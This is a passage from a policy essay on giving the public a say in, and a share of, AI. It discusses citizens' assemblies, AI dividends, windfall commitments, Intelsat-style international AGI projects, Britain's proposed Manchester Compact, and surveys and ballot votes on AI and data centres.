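Ireland has been slower on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the committee recommended one again in June 2026, when its vice chair was still urging the government to set it up. In November 2026, a European Union panel of about 150 citizens finished 23 recommendations on protecting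 democracy, a subject that included technology. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) says they will inform the European Commission's work, which leaves the Commission free to ignore them.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* would have more force. A council of citizens chosen by lot would approve a small set of constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to adopt one to get federal contracts. This would restrain the government as well as the companies. If the council approved only constitutions that ruled out mass surveillance, the Pentagon could not buy a model that permitted it. A president might want to abolish a council with that power, so Congress would need to establish it by law. Somebody would also have to test whether the models followed their constitutions.

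Landemore wants a much larger, three-stage process. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations. She expects the result to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but which makes violations embarrassing.

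She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of leading AI models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. A model that summarised everyone's answers might therefore skew them towards its own values. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own power, which is a good reason to let outsiders check the summaries against the raw answers.

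In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) suggest that a global assembly could help slow the AI race. They compare the race to a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Each hunter prefers the stag but will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Companies and countries might likewise slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same. That trust requires a way to verify what rivals are doing and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators working for one American company won't reassure China. Randomly chosen citizens from many countries might seem more neutral, but they would still need technical experts to do the verifying, and the American and Chinese governments would have to let those experts in.

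### Slow assemblies and ignorant members

Assemblies take months to organise, and their members usually start out knowing little about AI. In the Swiss survey, 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers both objections by limiting what assemblies do. An assembly can decide in advance how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether they stayed within those limits, all at its own pace. It should not work out why a model malfunctioned or choose the response to an emergency, because those jobs need speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy.

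This division of work is convincing, though the two roles can't be fully separated. People can't sensibly decide how much risk to accept without some idea of how large it is. AI experts disagree enormously about that, so members would have to hear from several of them.

### A share of the money

Several proposals would give people a share of AI's profits whether or not they had a say in how it was built. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* mentions two. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every American an automatic stake in AI companies. Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future spent millions to defeat, proposed an "AI dividend" as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

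A government can buy shares for such a fund, take them as a tax or persuade companies to donate them. Buying 5% of AI companies worth $5 trillion in total would cost $250 billion, or about $735 for each American. If the companies paid their shareholders $200 billion a year, the fund would get $10 billion, or about $29 a person. To pay everyone $10,000 a year from the same 5%, the companies would have to pay out $68 trillion, more than twice the current size of the American economy. A small stake would therefore replace wages only if AI made the economy vastly larger. A government that expects less growth would need a much larger stake or ordinary taxes to replace wages.

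Owning shares does not guarantee control. In 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly grants it had already promised. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A public fund that bought every Anthropic share on the market still could not outvote the company's seven founders.

A windfall commitment is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. The best-known version comes from *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. In the report's example, a company would give away 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that made $100 billion would owe nothing, while one that made $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. Companies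 might agree to this because the promise costs almost nothing to make today, but they would have a strong reason to escape it once it became expensive. OpenAI dropped a similar commitment, its cap on investors' returns, long before the cap applied. A windfall commitment therefore needs to be a contract that somebody outside the company can enforce.

Governments can also provide computing power, so universities and small companies don't have to rely on the largest AI developers. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, cost £225 million. In 2023 an American task force estimated that a national AI research resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about 300 times that amount on computing power. Public machines on this scale can help researchers test models and study their risks, but they can't compete at the frontier.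 The AI Now Institute, which opposes concentrated power in the technology industry, argues that spending public money on "public-interest AI" clearly benefits technology companies, but much less clearly benefits everyone else. For example, Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so a good part of such spending goes to the industry it is meant to counterbalance.

### Income without a vote

A dividend would replace lost wages but not the leverage workers have while others need their labour. If the recipients also had no vote, they would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid them, like the slave with a generous master in Philip Pettit's example.

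Alaska's oil dividend shows what recipients gain from being able to vote. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans had no secure right to the money, but they could vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had campaigned on restoring the full dividend. The legislature did not approve the full amount, so voting gave Alaskans influence but did not guarantee the money. People in another country who lived on payments from an American AI fund would not have even that influence.

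### Intelsat and its votes

Building the leading AI system jointly would be one way to give other countries both a share and a say. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) models this on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 and which built the first global network of communications satellites. Members invested money and got satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Their votes were proportional to their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it could not make them without some European support.

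The United States had enough of a lead to build the network alone, but it chose to share because it wanted influence in developing countries and needed ground stations abroad. It had also promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 the new terms capped its vote at 40%. This is an encouraging contrast with the Quebec Agreement.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so any four of the United States' eight partners could block them.

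Voting rules don't help if the country that hosts the data centres seizes them. Forethought would put half the computing power outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding member a kill switch, and divide the encrypted model among the founding members so that nobody could use it without six of them. These measures are much stronger than a promise, but they would have to work against the country with the most powerful army and intelligence services. The timing is also a problem, because the draft treaty gives members up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent terms, and by then the United States might not need its partners.

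Countries outside the project would have to stop training frontier models. In return they would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and 10% of the equity to split among them. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, a country with 3% of the world's people, roughly Nigeria's share, would get about $1.8 billion, or $7 a person. Its stake of less than 0.2% would be far below the 1% of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board.

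Forethought admits that the small founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks a fairer plan might be impossible to achieve. Nigeria would probably be better off than if one American company or the American government built AGI alone. But it would give up the right to build its own AGI in exchange for benefits that other countries could withdraw.

### The Manchester Compact

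The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an agreement on rules instead of a joint project. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out what Burnham wants in a "Manchester Compact". He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to report risks and incidents to governments and the public, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks. He also wants AI to serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

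Nobody has agreed to the Compact yet. G20 agreements are not usually binding, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. That could give other countries an excuse to wait too. The G20's current priorities are also rather different. Its *The AI Prosperity Compact* (September 2026) opens with AI's potential for productivity, industry and growth.

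Under Burnham's plan, people outside the leading AI states would learn more about the dangers, and he has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. But those people would not get a share of the profits or a vote. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that earlier G20 documents on AI largely did not examine ownership or the distribution of profits, and Burnham's four points don't mention them either.

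### What the public wants

Surveys show that people want someone to control AI and don't trust the companies to do it. In the Swiss survey, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly, and only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop it responsibly. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

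It is less clear that people want to do the governing themselves. A British petition for a citizens' assembly on AI, whose recommendations the government would have to enact, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Few people may have heard of the petition, but it did not come from a mass movement.

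The Collective Intelligence Project and Windfall Trust asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how they would run a global fund for AI wealth. While the fund was small, 52% wanted a small team of experts to run it, but 69% preferred a large representative council once it was global. More people wanted the council's members chosen for expertise (48%) than elected (34%). Most distrusted their own governments, and 67% wanted the fund to send cash directly to people. The respondents were online volunteers, two thirds of them under 35, so these figures don't represent the world's population. Still, they suggest that people who want AI's wealth distributed more fairly may not want politicians to manage it.

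Many Americans had a more direct say on 3 November 2026, when they voted on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results probably overstate national opposition. Opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of who voters think should control superintelligence.

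Still, these votes could restrict what companies build, which none of the consultations on AI's values could do. Local voters had that power because a data centre needs land, electricity and water in a particular place. A company that loses in one town can look for another, and the first town will have no more say than before over the models the company trains elsewhere.
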